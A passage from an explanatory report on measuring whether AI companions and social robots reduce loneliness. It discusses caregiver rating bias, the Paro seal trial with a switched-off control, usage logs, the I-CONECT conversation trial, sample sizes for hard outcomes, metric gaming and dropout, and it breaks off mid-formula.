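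The evidence that patients and caregivers agree well on visible things and poorly on feelings is patchy. In the European study, agreement was 0.15 for household chores, 0.11 for mood and 0.09 for friendships, so the order is as expected but all three are poor. Agreement on memory was only 0.06, probably because many patients were unaware of their own memory loss. In *Caregiver rating bias in mild cognitive impairment and mild Alzheimer's disease*, however, Pfeifer, Drobetz and colleagues (2013) found better agreement on depression (0.49) than on daily functioning (0.38) among 101 pairs. Low agreement on a visible behavior may be due to the patient's mistake, so it isn't a good reason to distrust the caregiver.

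It is also unclear which caregivers to ask. In the English homes, relatives' scores on a general health questionnaire correlated with residents' own at 0.45, and staff's at only 0.18. But *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia* (Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues, 2020) found that, among people receiving care at home, nurses' ratings followed patients' answers more closely than relatives' did. A researcher who has a choice should probably ask whoever spends the most time with the person, and keep asking the same caregiver.

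### When the companion helps the caregiver

Caregivers' own state affects how they rate the person they look after. Schulz, Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Magnitude and causes of bias among family caregivers rating Alzheimer disease patients*, interviewed 105 patients and their family caregivers twice, a year apart. The caregivers rated the patients' suffering higher than the patients did, and the gap was wider when the caregiver was depressed, burdened or in poor health. Pfeifer's group also found that burden helped explain the gaps in ratings of apathy, daily functioning and quality of life, but not of depression.

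Caregivers may be projecting their own lives onto the patient. In *Quality of life in dementia* (Arons, Krabbe and colleagues, 2013), 175 caregivers rated their own health and the patient's from 0 to 100, three times over a year. The two ratings correlated each time, at between 0.20 and 0.43. Answers to more specific questions, about matters such as mobility and pain, did not correlate significantly. Projection would explain this pattern, but many of the pairs were married couples, who often go through bad years together, so their ratings could correlate without it.

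Some studies do not find this bias. In *Depression in Alzheimer patients* (1993), caregivers' ratings of patients' depression were unrelated to the caregivers' own depression. In *Assessment of depression in dementia patients* (1994), Teri and Truax defend caregivers' reports. They had caregivers rate a standard video as well as their own patient. The video is a useful check because every caregiver sees the same person, so differences between their ratings of it must come from the caregivers.

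As with users' own scores, a constant bias cancels out when researchers subtract a caregiver's first rating from her second. The trouble starts when the bias itself changes:

change in rating = change in the person + change in the caregiver's bias

Randomization cancels the last term only if it is the same in both groups, and a companion could easily make it different. Suppose a talking robot answers a man's repeated questions all afternoon and his wife gets some rest. In the analysis by Römhild and colleagues, caregivers rated the patient's quality of life about 0.10 points lower, relative to the patient's own rating, for each extra point on a standard scale of caregiver burden. If the robot reduced the wife's burden by 15 points, roughly one standard deviation, she might rate her husband's quality of life 1.5 points higher though nothing had changed for him, which is half of what the researchers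 considered an important difference. The estimate is rough because it comes from comparing different caregivers and because a related measure of distress showed the opposite pattern.

Advocates of care technology often promise a "double benefit" of more efficient care and greater well-being for users. *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a review of the evidence for this, found that more studies of the robotic seal Paro looked at whether it reduced problems such as agitation than at whether it had positive effects on well-being. Agitation distresses the person and exhausts the caregiver, so a report that someone is "much calmer" could reflect a benefit to either of them, or it could mean that the person has stopped asking for things.

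Relief for caregivers is worth paying for, and a wife who sleeps better may be kinder and more patient with her husband. But researchers should measure that relief separately, by asking caregivers how they are doing as well as how the user is. They should also expect some caregivers to underrate the companion. A son who feels guilty that a machine keeps his father company may judge it harshly, and so may a care worker who has to charge it, clean it and find it when it goes missing.

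### Parents and teachers

To assess children, researchers usually ask parents and teachers, who often disagree because they see the child in different places. In a 1987 analysis, the psychologist Thomas Achenbach and his colleagues found that ratings of children's problems by adults in different roles correlated at only about 0.28. Both adults can be right, since a child can be miserable at school and cheerful at home.

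Parents can report on sleep, meals and arguments about screens, but many in the Australian survey didn't know their child had used a companion. A parent may also welcome a product that keeps a child quiet, or blame it for moodiness that has another cause.

Teachers have an advantage as observers because most won't know which pupils use a companion. If a trial kept teachers from finding out, their reports on who sits alone at lunch would be close to blinded observations. But teachers don't see pupils in the evening, when a teenager might be talking to a chatbot until two in the morning.

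### Clinicians who interview both sides

Clinicians can combine the patient's account with a caregiver's. The best-known tool for this is the Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia, and a guide of the same name explains how to use it (Alexopoulos, 2002). The clinician first asks someone who sees the patient often, such as a relative or nurse, about the past week, then interviews and observes the patient. If the two accounts conflict, the clinician goes back to both people. The final score is the clinician's own judgment.

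The scale has 19 items, including sadness, irritability, appetite, sleep and pessimism, each scored from 0 (absent) to 2 (severe). A total above 10 suggests probable major depression, and a total below 6 usually means no significant symptoms. The clinician scores slowed movement and speech from observation alone. The original study, *Cornell Scale for Depression in Dementia* (1988), found agreement of 0.67 between raters, much higher than the usual agreement between patients and caregivers.

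A study of depression in patients with dementia shows why it helps to ask someone besides the patient. HCPLive's *Use Objective Test Results as Your Guide* reports that the physician Lea Watson used the Cornell Scale and identified depression in 37% of the patients. Most of the depressed patients didn't recognize it, though those who said they were depressed were usually right. Caregivers recognized only 60% of the cases, and even that figure may be too high, because the study judged them against the Cornell score, which is partly based on the caregiver's account.

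The scale can be biased even when the clinician doesn't know about the robot, because she still interviews a daughter who does. If the daughter's optimism lowers six items by one point each, a score of 11 becomes 5, and the patient moves from probable major depression to no significant symptoms. The clinician may catch some of this when she meets the patient, but she can't observe how the patient slept last week. The scale also has no item on loneliness, so a companion could relieve loneliness without changing the score much.

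Companion robot trials that used the scale have been small. The two in the review by Gou and colleagues had 24 and 43 participants, too few to detect a modest effect on depression.

### A robotic seal with the power off

The best model for a trial with trained observers is an Australian study of Paro, a robot that moves and sounds like a baby seal. For *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) enrolled 415 people with dementia in 28 care facilities. They randomly assigned whole facilities rather than individuals so that residents in one group wouldn't come across another group's robot. Residents got Paro in nine facilities, the same seal with its robotic features disabled in ten, and their usual care in nine.

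Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, an assistant followed a short script to give the resident the seal, left, and came back 15 minutes later. Staff in earlier studies had stayed to encourage the resident, but here nobody did, so the results don't depend on that encouragement. The researchers filmed residents for 15 minutes before a session and 15 minutes during it. Coders then measured how long each person showed pleasure, anger or agitation, and how long they looked at or talked to the seal. Care staff separately rated each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks, on a scale from 14 to 70.

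The table shows the results after ten weeks, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive number means the first group named did better. The video scores measure time, so they aren't comparable with the staff's scores.

| Measure | Robot against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care | Robot against switched-off seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure (video) | 1.1 (0.3 to 1.9) | 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.1) | 0.8 (−0.2 to 1.7) |
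| Less agitation (video) | 3.3 (0.9 to 5.8) | 2.1 (−0.5 to 4.6) | 1.3 (−1.7 to 4.2) |
| Less agitation (staff ratings) | 1.9 (−2.0 to 5.8) | 0.9 (−4.1 to 5.9) | 1.0 (−3.8 to 5.8) |
| Looking at the seal (video) | – | – | 13.1 (9.1 to 17.1) |
| Talking (video) | – | – | 3.6 (0.8 to 6.4) |

By including a switched-off seal, the researchers could see that something soft to hold and a visit from an assistant might account for much of the robot's effect. Without that comparison, they would have concluded that a robot calms people with dementia and gives them pleasure. The switched-off seal reduced agitation, as measured from video, by 2.1 points, about three-fifths of the robot's 3.3-point reduction. Both seals reduced the time residents spent with a blank expression by similar amounts.

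Residents looked at the working robot much more than at the switched-off seal, and the difference was about as large in week 10 as in week 1. Their pleasure was also 5.5 points higher with the working robot in the first week, but by week 5 the difference had fallen to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. So a product can hold people's attention for weeks after most of the added enjoyment has gone, which is a good reason not to treat engagement as a sign of benefit.

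These results don't prove that the switched-off seal works as well as the robot. The interval for agitation includes an advantage for the robot of up to 4.2 points, which is more than its measured advantage over usual care. The benefits were also small, at 0.12 standard deviations for agitation and 0.20 for pleasure. The researchers made 25 comparisons on their main measures, so about one would be significant by chance. The difference in looking is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in agitation (p = 0.008) is less certain.

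The video also showed more anger among residents with the robot than among those with usual care in weeks 1 and 5. A satisfaction survey would probably have missed this. When the researchers watched the recordings, the anger seemed to come from things like residents being interrupted, other residents grabbing the robot, and the robot being taken away at the end. A small group of residents accounted for most of the anger.

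### How blind the observers were

The coders could see whether a resident was holding a seal, so they weren't fully blinded. The researchers instead gave each coder videos from only one group and had the teams work in separate places. A coder who didn't know about the other groups had no reason to favor the robot over the switched-off seal.

This also created a risk that residents in the robot group would seem happier because the team coding them was quicker to call an expression "pleasure". That is less worrying because agreement between coders was very high, at 0.95, and the researchers compared each person's behavior during a session with their behavior just before it, which removes much of the effect of any difference in strictness.

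Care staff's ratings showed no significant difference in agitation between the groups, although the video showed one. Staff may have missed it. Many also didn't fill in the form, and the researchers replaced missing scores with each resident's previous score, which tends to hide change. But the staff could have been right. Three 15-minute sessions a week take up less than 1% of a person's waking time, so a resident might be calmer while holding the seal and just as agitated the rest of the fortnight. Staff also knew what their residents were getting and still didn't report a clear benefit. Caregivers evidently don't always exaggerate a product's benefits, although these staff had little to gain from residents being calmer for 45 minutes a week.

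Other research on Paro has mostly found more limited benefits. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a 2021 review, includes a 12-week trial in New Zealand that compared 17 people who had sessions with Paro with 17 who did activities such as crafts or bingo. Residents in the Paro group reported slightly less loneliness, but staff ratings of their quality of life didn't improve. Residents may have become less lonely in a way staff couldn't see, or they may have answered favorably out of politeness. A trial with only these two measures can't show which explanation is correct.

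Paro may also help some people more than others. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes an analysis of a ten-week program in which people with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more. The researchers who did the analysis recommended using Paro only for people with low to moderate agitation. Paro may therefore help the most agitated residents least, though staff would presumably most like to calm them.

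### An inactive version of a talking companion

Researchers testing a talking companion need a comparison that people will willingly use for weeks, but that lacks whatever the researchers think helps. A robotic seal can be compared with the same seal switched off, because a person with dementia may still enjoy stroking it as a soft toy. This is harder with ElliQ, which is a lamp-sized object that does nothing when switched off, as most users would notice within a minute.

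One possible comparison is the same robot without conversation, which would still give the weather, play music and remind people about their pills. If users of the full version did no better, the benefit would come from the reminders or from having something new in the house. Researchers could also keep the conversation but make it impersonal, as De Freitas and colleagues did with a chatbot that avoided emotional replies. A third option is human company. *PARO ROBOT INTERACTION DECREASES PAIN AND AGITATION SCORES IN HOSPITALIZED OLDER* (Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues, 2023) reports a hospital trial that used this comparison, in which 45 patients spent time with Paro and 42 with a research assistant.

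A stripped-down companion used as a control can annoy people. If a woman asks her robot how it slept and it reads her the weather forecast, she may end the month in a worse mood than if she had never had it, and the full version will then look better than it is. Moyle and colleagues could check for this because they also had a usual-care group. A companion trial should include one too, since an agency deciding whether to buy the product needs to know how it compares with usual care anyway.

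Hiding a user's group from observers is harder when the product talks, because a recording of the conversation reveals it. Researchers could instead record the user while the companion is out of the room, perhaps during a weekly phone call in which a stranger asks the same few questions. Someone would cut any mention of the device before the observers listened for signs such as laughter, interest in other people and plans for the week. Recording a phone call is also much less intrusive than putting a camera in the user's kitchen.

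The coders should then guess which group each person was in. With two equal groups and 100 recordings, blind guessing would average about 50 correct answers and fall between 40 and 60 in 95% of trials. If the coders got 75 right, they might have picked up clues about the product, or its effect might be obvious. Asking them what they based their guesses on would help to tell which.

Observers still can't see loneliness, so their coding would have to supplement users' answers. The two are more useful together because they tend to be wrong for different reasons. In the earlier invented example, a favorable answer from a user had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raised an official's estimate that the companion helps from 30% to 34%. Suppose blinded coders notice an improvement in 50% of users whom a companion helps and 25% of those it doesn't, a ratio of 2. If the errors are independent, a favorable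 answer and a favorable coding together have a ratio of 2.4, which would raise the estimate from 30% to 51%.

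## Behavioral and clinical measures

Companies often present heavy use of an AI companion as evidence that it helps. ElliQ's maker cited more than 30 interactions a day when explaining a claim about loneliness. Usage data are attractive because the product records them automatically, so a user's poor memory or politeness can't distort them. Phone records, cognitive tests and hospital admissions share this advantage to varying degrees. But none of them measures loneliness, so researchers must work out what a change in each one means for a person's welfare.

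### Thirty interactions a day

Usage logs show how often someone talks to a companion robot, but not why. A woman may talk to hers 30 times a day because it comforts her, because she is in the habit of asking it the time, or because she has nobody else to talk to. ElliQ also starts conversations itself, so its totals may partly depend on how often its designers programmed it to do this.

Choi, Lee and Park studied how people use Hyodol, a South Korean companion robot. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* describes it as a 20-inch doll that plays the part of a grandchild, responds when people pet it or hold its hand, and reminds them to take their medicine. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, the researchers sorted users into three types by how they engaged with the robot, and the falls in loneliness and depression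 in some groups were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the robot had helped, even though they could describe in detail how people used it.

Hyodol may still have an effect. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* cites earlier research linking the robot to fewer depressive symptoms, better quality of life and more reliable use of medication.

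Studies have found conflicting links between how much people use AI and how lonely they become. The scoping review describes a study of 291 older people who lived alone and had an AI smart speaker, in which frequent users became less lonely over two months. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, the heaviest users ended up lonelier. People in both studies chose how much to use the product, so neither result shows what heavy use does to loneliness.

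Usage logs may be better evidence of how a person is doing than of whether the product helps. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* used logs from the Hyodol robot to identify people at risk of depression. The model caught most of those at risk but also flagged many people who were not. Suppose 20 of 100 users are depressed, and a model flags 18 of them along with 40 of the other 80. Fewer than a third of the 58 people flagged would be depressed. Such a model could still help a nurse decide whom to phone first.

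Usage data are better at ruling out a benefit than at showing one. If a robot has been unplugged since March, it is unlikely to be the reason its owner feels better in August. In a randomized trial, researchers can also use the logs to check whether participants assigned to the companion used it.

### A trial of conversation that tested memory

Cognitive tests are less vulnerable to politeness than satisfaction surveys, because grateful participants can't recall more words just to please the researchers. The Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Clinical Trial (I-CONECT) used such a test to find out whether regular conversation protects cognitive function in isolated people aged 75 and over. Participants talked with trained human interviewers, but developers are now building AI versions.

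The researchers randomly assigned 186 people, 100 of whom had mild cognitive impairment, to two groups. Both groups got a ten-minute phone call every week, and one group also had 30-minute video conversations four times a week for six months, then twice a week for another six. The main outcome was the score on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a 30-point test of memory, attention, language and other abilities, given by assessors who didn't know which group each person was in.

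The trial's protocol, *The Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Clinical Trial (I-CONECT) in Socially Isolated Adults*, called for 320 people. When the pandemic moved testing to the telephone, the MoCA had to omit its visual items, so the scores were no longer comparable with earlier ones. The main result therefore rests on 56 people who finished their six-month test before the pandemic, according to Alzforum's *A Chat Every Other Day Keeps Dementia at Bay?*

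Among the 31 participants with mild cognitive impairment, those who had the conversations scored 1.75 points higher than those who had only the phone calls (p = 0.03). The 25 participants with normal cognition did not benefit on this test. Hiroko Dodge, who led the trial, compared the difference to the effect of ten years of aging. But the p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.3 points, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

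The other cognitive results are mixed. People with normal cognition did better on a word-fluency test after six months but not after twelve, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests they ran. Brain scans suggested stronger connections in a network involved in attention, but only 15 people had usable scans from both the start and six months.

Later analyses have looked for the people who gained most. In *Internet‐Based Conversational Engagement Clinical Trial (I‐CONECT)* (2025), Dodge and her colleagues estimate that the top 30% of responders could delay cognitive decline by six months or more. Picking the best responders after a trial tends to exaggerate a treatment's benefit, so this estimate needs testing on new participants.

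The results on well-being were quite different from those on cognition. Participants' satisfaction with their social lives improved in both groups, and the researchers took this as a sign that even a ten-minute weekly call helps people feel connected. The conversations may have improved people's thinking without making them feel any better than the phone calls did, so a cognitive test can't replace questions about loneliness.

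### Whether the conversations led to more contact

More time with friends and family would be a sign that a companion isn't replacing people. In *I-CONECT intervention effects on weekly time spent outside of home*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 5,495 weekly reports from 154 participants and found no overall effect on time spent out of the house and none on contact with family. In separate analyses, people with normal cognition who had the conversations increased their time out of the house more than the comparison group, and people with mild cognitive impairment became more likely to contact friends.

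Time out increased by only about 0.6 points on an eight-point scale by week 48. The pandemic reduced the same score by about 1.8 points, three times the effect of the conversations. The researchers also made six subgroup comparisons, and the result for time out (p = 0.015) would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for that many.

The result for contact with friends (p = 0.001) would survive it, but it has another weakness. In the paper's model, people with mild cognitive impairment in the conversation group began with only about a quarter of the comparison group's odds of contacting a friend (0.264). Their relative odds then grew by 3.1% a week, which over 48 weeks gives

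0.264 × 1.031⁴⁸ ≈ 1.1

The users ended up about level with the comparison group. The conversations may have helped them catch up, or the users may have had a few unusually quiet weeks at the start and then returned to normal.

Missing data are a further problem. The analysis includes only 68 of the 94 people assigned to the conversations, compared with 86 of the other 92. If the missing people were the busiest or the frailest, the groups were no longer comparable.

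These measures of behavior were also self-reports. Participants told a caller how long they had been out and whether they had contacted anyone, so they could forget or exaggerate. Asking every week meant they had less to remember. The yes-or-no question about family could show little improvement, because between 87% and 100% of each group had already been in touch with family in the first week. Phone records could show how often people called and for how long, though they would miss visits and require participants to give up some privacy.

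### AI versions of the same idea

Dodge thinks people need human contact for emotional well-being, but that chatbots might stimulate the mind just as well. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that her team was investigating this. Barry Greenberg, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told a conference session on the trial that he doubted a robot could provide the same benefit, which he thought came from human interaction and the full range of emotional expression.

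I-CONECT's design offers some support for Dodge's view. In *The Internet-Based Conversational Engagement Trial (I-CONECT)*, Dodge, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that they changed each participant's interviewer every week to separate the effect of conversation from that of bonding with someone. So if the cognitive benefit is real, it probably doesn't depend on a close relationship. But the weekly changes also make the trial poor evidence for companions like Replika, which are meant to become a familiar friend.

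Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AI-CONECT*, describe a chatbot that follows the I-CONECT conversation protocol. They tested it on "virtual users", AI imitations of people who took part in the original trial. These simulated users contributed 49% of the words in conversations with the new chatbot, compared with 24% in conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers interpret this as greater engagement, which seems a reasonable goal for a chatbot meant to get people talking. But the result doesn't show that real people would talk more, let alone that their memory would improve.

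*An LLM-supported just-in-time adaptive intervention delivered by a socially assistive robot* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a much stronger test. The researchers intend to randomly assign 126 people with mild cognitive impairment in Jinan, China, to cognitive training with a talking robot or on an ordinary computer. Both groups will have three sessions a week for 24 weeks, with a human facilitator present. Assessors who don't know who used the robot will then give everyone the MoCA, a cognitive screening test, and the researchers will follow participants for another 12 weeks. They also plan to measure how far expectations and novelty affect the results. They had not begun recruiting in July 2026, and the study is due to run until June 2028.

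Even a clear success in this trial wouldn't show that talking to an AI protects people's memory. The robot will use preset rules to make tasks harder when someone gets at least 80% right quickly enough in two consecutive blocks, and easier when they struggle, while the computer will follow a fixed schedule. The language model will only supply encouragement. The robot group might therefore improve because the exercises suit them better. The researchers acknowledge that they are testing the whole package rather than the robot or the language model alone.

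Cognitive tests can be biased even when the assessors are blinded. Ma and colleagues found that people pointed more accurately with a computer mouse when told it was "new". People who expect a robot to sharpen their memory may similarly try harder on the test. Practice can also raise scores, though it should do so about equally in both groups.

### Sensors, hormones and medical records

Researchers can also measure things that people don't consciously control or that someone else records. The table lists measures an agency might consider for a trial of an AI companion.

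| Measure | A change that could mean the companion helps | What else could explain it | Use with AI companions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep and movement sensors | Sounder sleep, more activity | Medication, pain, weather | Mostly attempts to detect loneliness |
| Stress hormones, such as cortisol | Lower average levels | Time of day, illness, steroid drugs | Not part of the main trials |
| Diagnosed depression | Fewer new cases | Fewer visits to a doctor | Trials have mostly used symptom scores |
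| Emergency visits | Fewer visits | Reluctance to seek help | Users' own reports in New York |
| Admission to a care home | Later admission | Money, available places, a relative's health | Most trials too short to measure it |
| Death | Fewer deaths | Differences in health at the start | Most trials too short to measure it |

Several behavioral and clinical measures can improve for bad reasons. A man may make fewer emergency visits because his robot reminds him to take his heart pills, or because he now tells the robot about his chest pain instead of calling an ambulance. Counts of depression diagnoses can also mislead, because a companion that persuades people to see a doctor will raise them, perhaps while helping those people. Researchers can avoid this second problem by interviewing everyone on the same dates, whether or not they have sought help.

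Symptom scores are easier to collect than diagnoses. The scoping review describes a study of an AI voice companion in care facilities, in which 23 of 28 participants completed four weeks. Depression and anxiety scores fell, particularly among people who were worst off at the start, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern.

Some researchers hope to detect loneliness directly from behavior. One study in the scoping review used sensor data from 18 people in the United States and 15 in Japan and reported 96% accuracy. *Detecting cognitive impairment and psychological well-being among older adults* (Mu, Bibars and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the faces, voices, words and estimated heart rates of 39 I-CONECT participants on video. Given one isolated and one less isolated person, its best model would identify the more isolated one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.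 The best models for well-being and cognition showed significant biases related to age, sex and education.

These systems rely on self-report more than they seem to. Mu and colleagues trained their models to predict people's questionnaire scores on isolation and well-being. If lonely men tend to deny that they are lonely, a model trained on their answers will learn to classify them as content. Such a model might still help in a trial, because gratitude for a robot wouldn't make its scores more favorable, as it might a participant's answers. But researchers would first have to show that its scores track changes in a person's loneliness, not just differences between people.

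### Satisfied patients who died sooner

Researchers have compared satisfaction with later outcomes for much longer in medicine than in the study of AI companions. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) used a US national survey in which adults rated their doctors' communication and their health care overall. The most satisfied quarter of patients were slightly less likely than the least satisfied quarter to visit an emergency department the following year, but they were more likely to be admitted to hospital and spent about 9% more on health care. Over an average of 3.9 years, 1,396 of 36,428 patients died, and the risk of death was 26% higher in the most satisfied quarter than in the least satisfied (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

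The researchers suggest that doctors may please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do them little good and sometimes harm them. Such doctors would closely resemble an AI companion that flatters its users. This explanation is far from established, because the researchers did not randomly assign patients to different levels of satisfaction.

Fenton and colleagues report that their most satisfied patients rated their own health better than the others did, and that the link between satisfaction and death grew stronger when they excluded people with poor health and several chronic diseases. They cite these findings in reply to the objection that very sick people may depend on their doctors, appreciate them more and die sooner.

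Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, re-examined the question with 92,952 people. They found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for factors such as age, income and education. Once they also adjusted for self-reported health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying within two years. The link appeared only in women, which the researchers had not predicted.

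They see this as evidence against the objection, since adjusting for health revealed the link instead of removing it. But the adjustment itself may have created the link. Suppose two women both describe their health as "good". One rates everything generously and is really in fair health, while the other rates everything harshly and is really in very good health. The generous woman will probably rate her doctor higher, and she is also more likely to die soon. Comparing people who report the same health could therefore make satisfaction look dangerous even if it had no effect on survival.

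Other findings also count against the idea that satisfying patients raises their risk of death. Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalyzed the data from 2000 to 2005. They found the link only for deaths that medical care couldn't have prevented, which is hard to explain if the care caused the deaths. More than half of patients also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking within a year. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* found that doctors whose patients received more low-value care didn't get better ratings.

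Hospitals with more satisfied patients often have better clinical outcomes. Among 25 US hospitals that treated heart attacks, those with higher patient satisfaction had lower death rates, even after researchers accounted for how well the hospitals followed treatment guidelines. Cardiovascular Business' *Patient satisfaction is associated with lower 30-day mortality rates* reports a similar result for older surgical patients at 180 hospitals, though satisfaction was unrelated to readmissions or major complications.

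Both sets of results could be correct. Averaging the ratings of hundreds of patients largely cancels out the differences between generous and harsh judges, so a hospital's average may partly reflect the quality of its care even if one patient's rating doesn't. Average ratings might likewise help compare two companions used by similar people. But heart-attack patients can notice whether nurses come quickly and explain things clearly, whereas a companion's users have to judge a slow change in their own lives. The medical evidence shows that satisfaction and survival don't reliably go together, but not that satisfaction is a warning sign.

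### How many people the hard outcomes need

Deaths and admissions are difficult to fake but rare. Only 907 people, or 1%, died during the two years that Jerant and colleagues studied. To compare the share of people in two groups who have an event, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a trial needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. Suppose 5% of older users would normally die in a year and a companion cut this to 4%. Detecting that would take about 6,700 people per group. If 30% would normally visit an emergency department and the companion cut this to 24%, about 850 per group would be enough. New York planned to place 834 robots in total.

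A large public program could detect a change in emergency visits, especially if it can use existing records instead of interviewing everyone. Washington State pays for ElliQ through Medicaid, which already keeps records of the care it covers. Many older users also have Medicare, the federal insurance program that pays most hospital bills for people over 65, so researchers would need those records too. Deaths are worth recording in any trial as a safety check, but few trials will be large enough to show that a companion changes how long people live.

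### When a measure becomes a target

Any measure becomes less trustworthy once a company is rewarded for improving it. Fenton and colleagues cite research showing that doctors whose pay depends more on patient satisfaction are more likely to order unnecessary services, such as advanced scans for new back pain. A companion's maker could increase daily interactions by sending more notifications, or increase calls to relatives by having the robot dial them every morning. If a chatbot were judged on the user's share of the words in a conversation, its maker could raise the score by having it say very little.

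Agencies can make it harder for companies to game these measures by choosing them before a trial begins and having someone other than the company collect the data. They can also pair each measure with another that would get worse if the company cheated. For example, if emergency visits fall because a robot discourages people from seeking help, admissions for advanced illness should eventually rise. An agency that pays a company for increasing family calls should check how long the calls last and whether the relatives stay on the line.

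### A few measures for each group

Measuring everything would tire participants, invade their privacy and produce some favorable results by chance. For most groups, two or three measures alongside direct questions about loneliness should be enough.

| Users | Measures to add | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Older people living alone | Calls and visits with other people, emergency visits | Illness can reduce outings and increase emergency visits |
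| People with mild cognitive impairment | Cognitive test by a blinded assessor, calls and outings | Better memory may not mean a happier life |
| People with dementia | Video-coded mood, sleep at night | A quieter person may be withdrawn rather than calm |
| People with an intellectual disability | Outings and activities they chose themselves | Staff may decide who goes out |
| Teenagers | Time with friends, sleep, school attendance | Term dates and exams affect all three |
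| People with depression or suicidal thoughts | Diagnostic interviews on fixed dates, emergency visits for self-harm | A rise in visits may mean that more people are seeking help |

Researchers should record in every trial how much people used the companion, but they should not treat usage as an outcome. Stress hormones and brain scans are suitable for studying how a companion might work, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to buy one, because someone whose cortisol has fallen may be just as lonely as before.

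## Long follow-up and studies that take the product away

Trials of AI companions have mostly lasted from a few minutes to three months, but a lonely person might keep a companion for years. Over that time the novelty wears off and using it becomes a habit. Friends who get fewer calls may gradually stop calling back, and dissatisfied users leave. Researchers can look for these changes by following people for a year or more, and can also take the companion away to see how they do without it.

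### How feelings about a chatbot change over a month

A month of talking to a chatbot can be long enough to reduce people's contact with others. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports on a trial of 12,365 French adults, half of whom had personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the control group they became lonelier, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. The trial can't show whether they would have kept withdrawing from other people or gone back to them once they got bored with the chatbot.

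Opinions of a chatbot can also change direction within a month. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already used Replika or Character.AI to talk once a week to a plain chatbot with no persona. After each of the four sessions, participants answered the same questions about the new chatbot as they had about their own companion. On a seven-point scale, their attachment to the new chatbot started 0.30 points lower than to their own. The gap widened to 0.79 points in the second week, then narrowed to 0.37 and 0.24. Researchers who stopped after two sessions would have thought people were losing interest and missed the rise in attachment over the next two.

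The first ratings probably reflected attitudes participants already had. Those who thought highly of their own companion tended to think highly of the new one too, although they had barely used it. Early satisfaction with a companion may likewise depend heavily on users' expectations.

Hwang and colleagues paid participants $6.50 a week, but only 84 of the 110 completed the fourth session. Dropout probably doesn't explain why attachment recovered, though. Week four had 11 fewer participants than week two, and those 11 would have had to score about four points below the average on a seven-point scale for their departure alone to narrow the gap by 0.55 points.

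The researchers fitted a curve to these ratings and predicted that most would match those of people's own companions after a few more sessions. That prediction is risky because the curve is based on so few points, and it also predicts that people would soon prefer the plain chatbot. Some differences also showed no sign of shrinking. After four weeks, people still expected to be 0.64 points less upset at losing the plain chatbot than at losing their own companion, almost exactly the same difference as after the first session. A month-long trial may therefore greatly underestimate how hard it is to give up a companion after years of use.

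### How satisfaction rises when nobody improves

In this invented example, 100 people start using a companion and rate it from 1 to 10. Fifty rate it 8, thirty rate it 6 and twenty rate it 3. Nobody changes their rating, and the companion has no effect on anyone's loneliness, but the people who like it least gradually stop using it.

| | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who rate it 8 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
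| Users who rate it 6 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Users who rate it 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average satisfaction | 6.4 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Average loneliness (20–80) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The company could accurately report that satisfaction rose with each survey, but this wouldn't show that people benefit more the longer they stay, because satisfaction would rise by the same amount even if everyone were becoming lonelier.

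Comparing the same people over time exposes the error. The 65 users who remain at month 12 already gave an average rating of 7.5 in month 1, so their average hasn't risen. But this comparison omits the 35 who left. Researchers need to keep surveying people after they leave, and to get every user's agreement to this before providing the product.

Dropout can also make a companion look worse than it is. A widower may join a choir, perhaps partly because his robot encouraged him to, then make friends and stop talking to the robot when he no longer needs it. If people like him drop out, the remaining users will be lonelier on average.

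### A year of chatbot use

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial comparing a chatbot with texting a stranger, followed adults for 12 months in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, which were four months apart. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots for social purposes. Those purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, which means many of these people weren't using a chatbot for company.

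Repeated surveys can help to show whether loneliness leads people to chatbots or chatbots make people lonely, because researchers can use earlier answers to predict later ones. In its simplest form, a model of this kind has two equations:

loneliness now = a × loneliness before + b × chatbot use before + error

chatbot use now = c × chatbot use before + d × loneliness before + error

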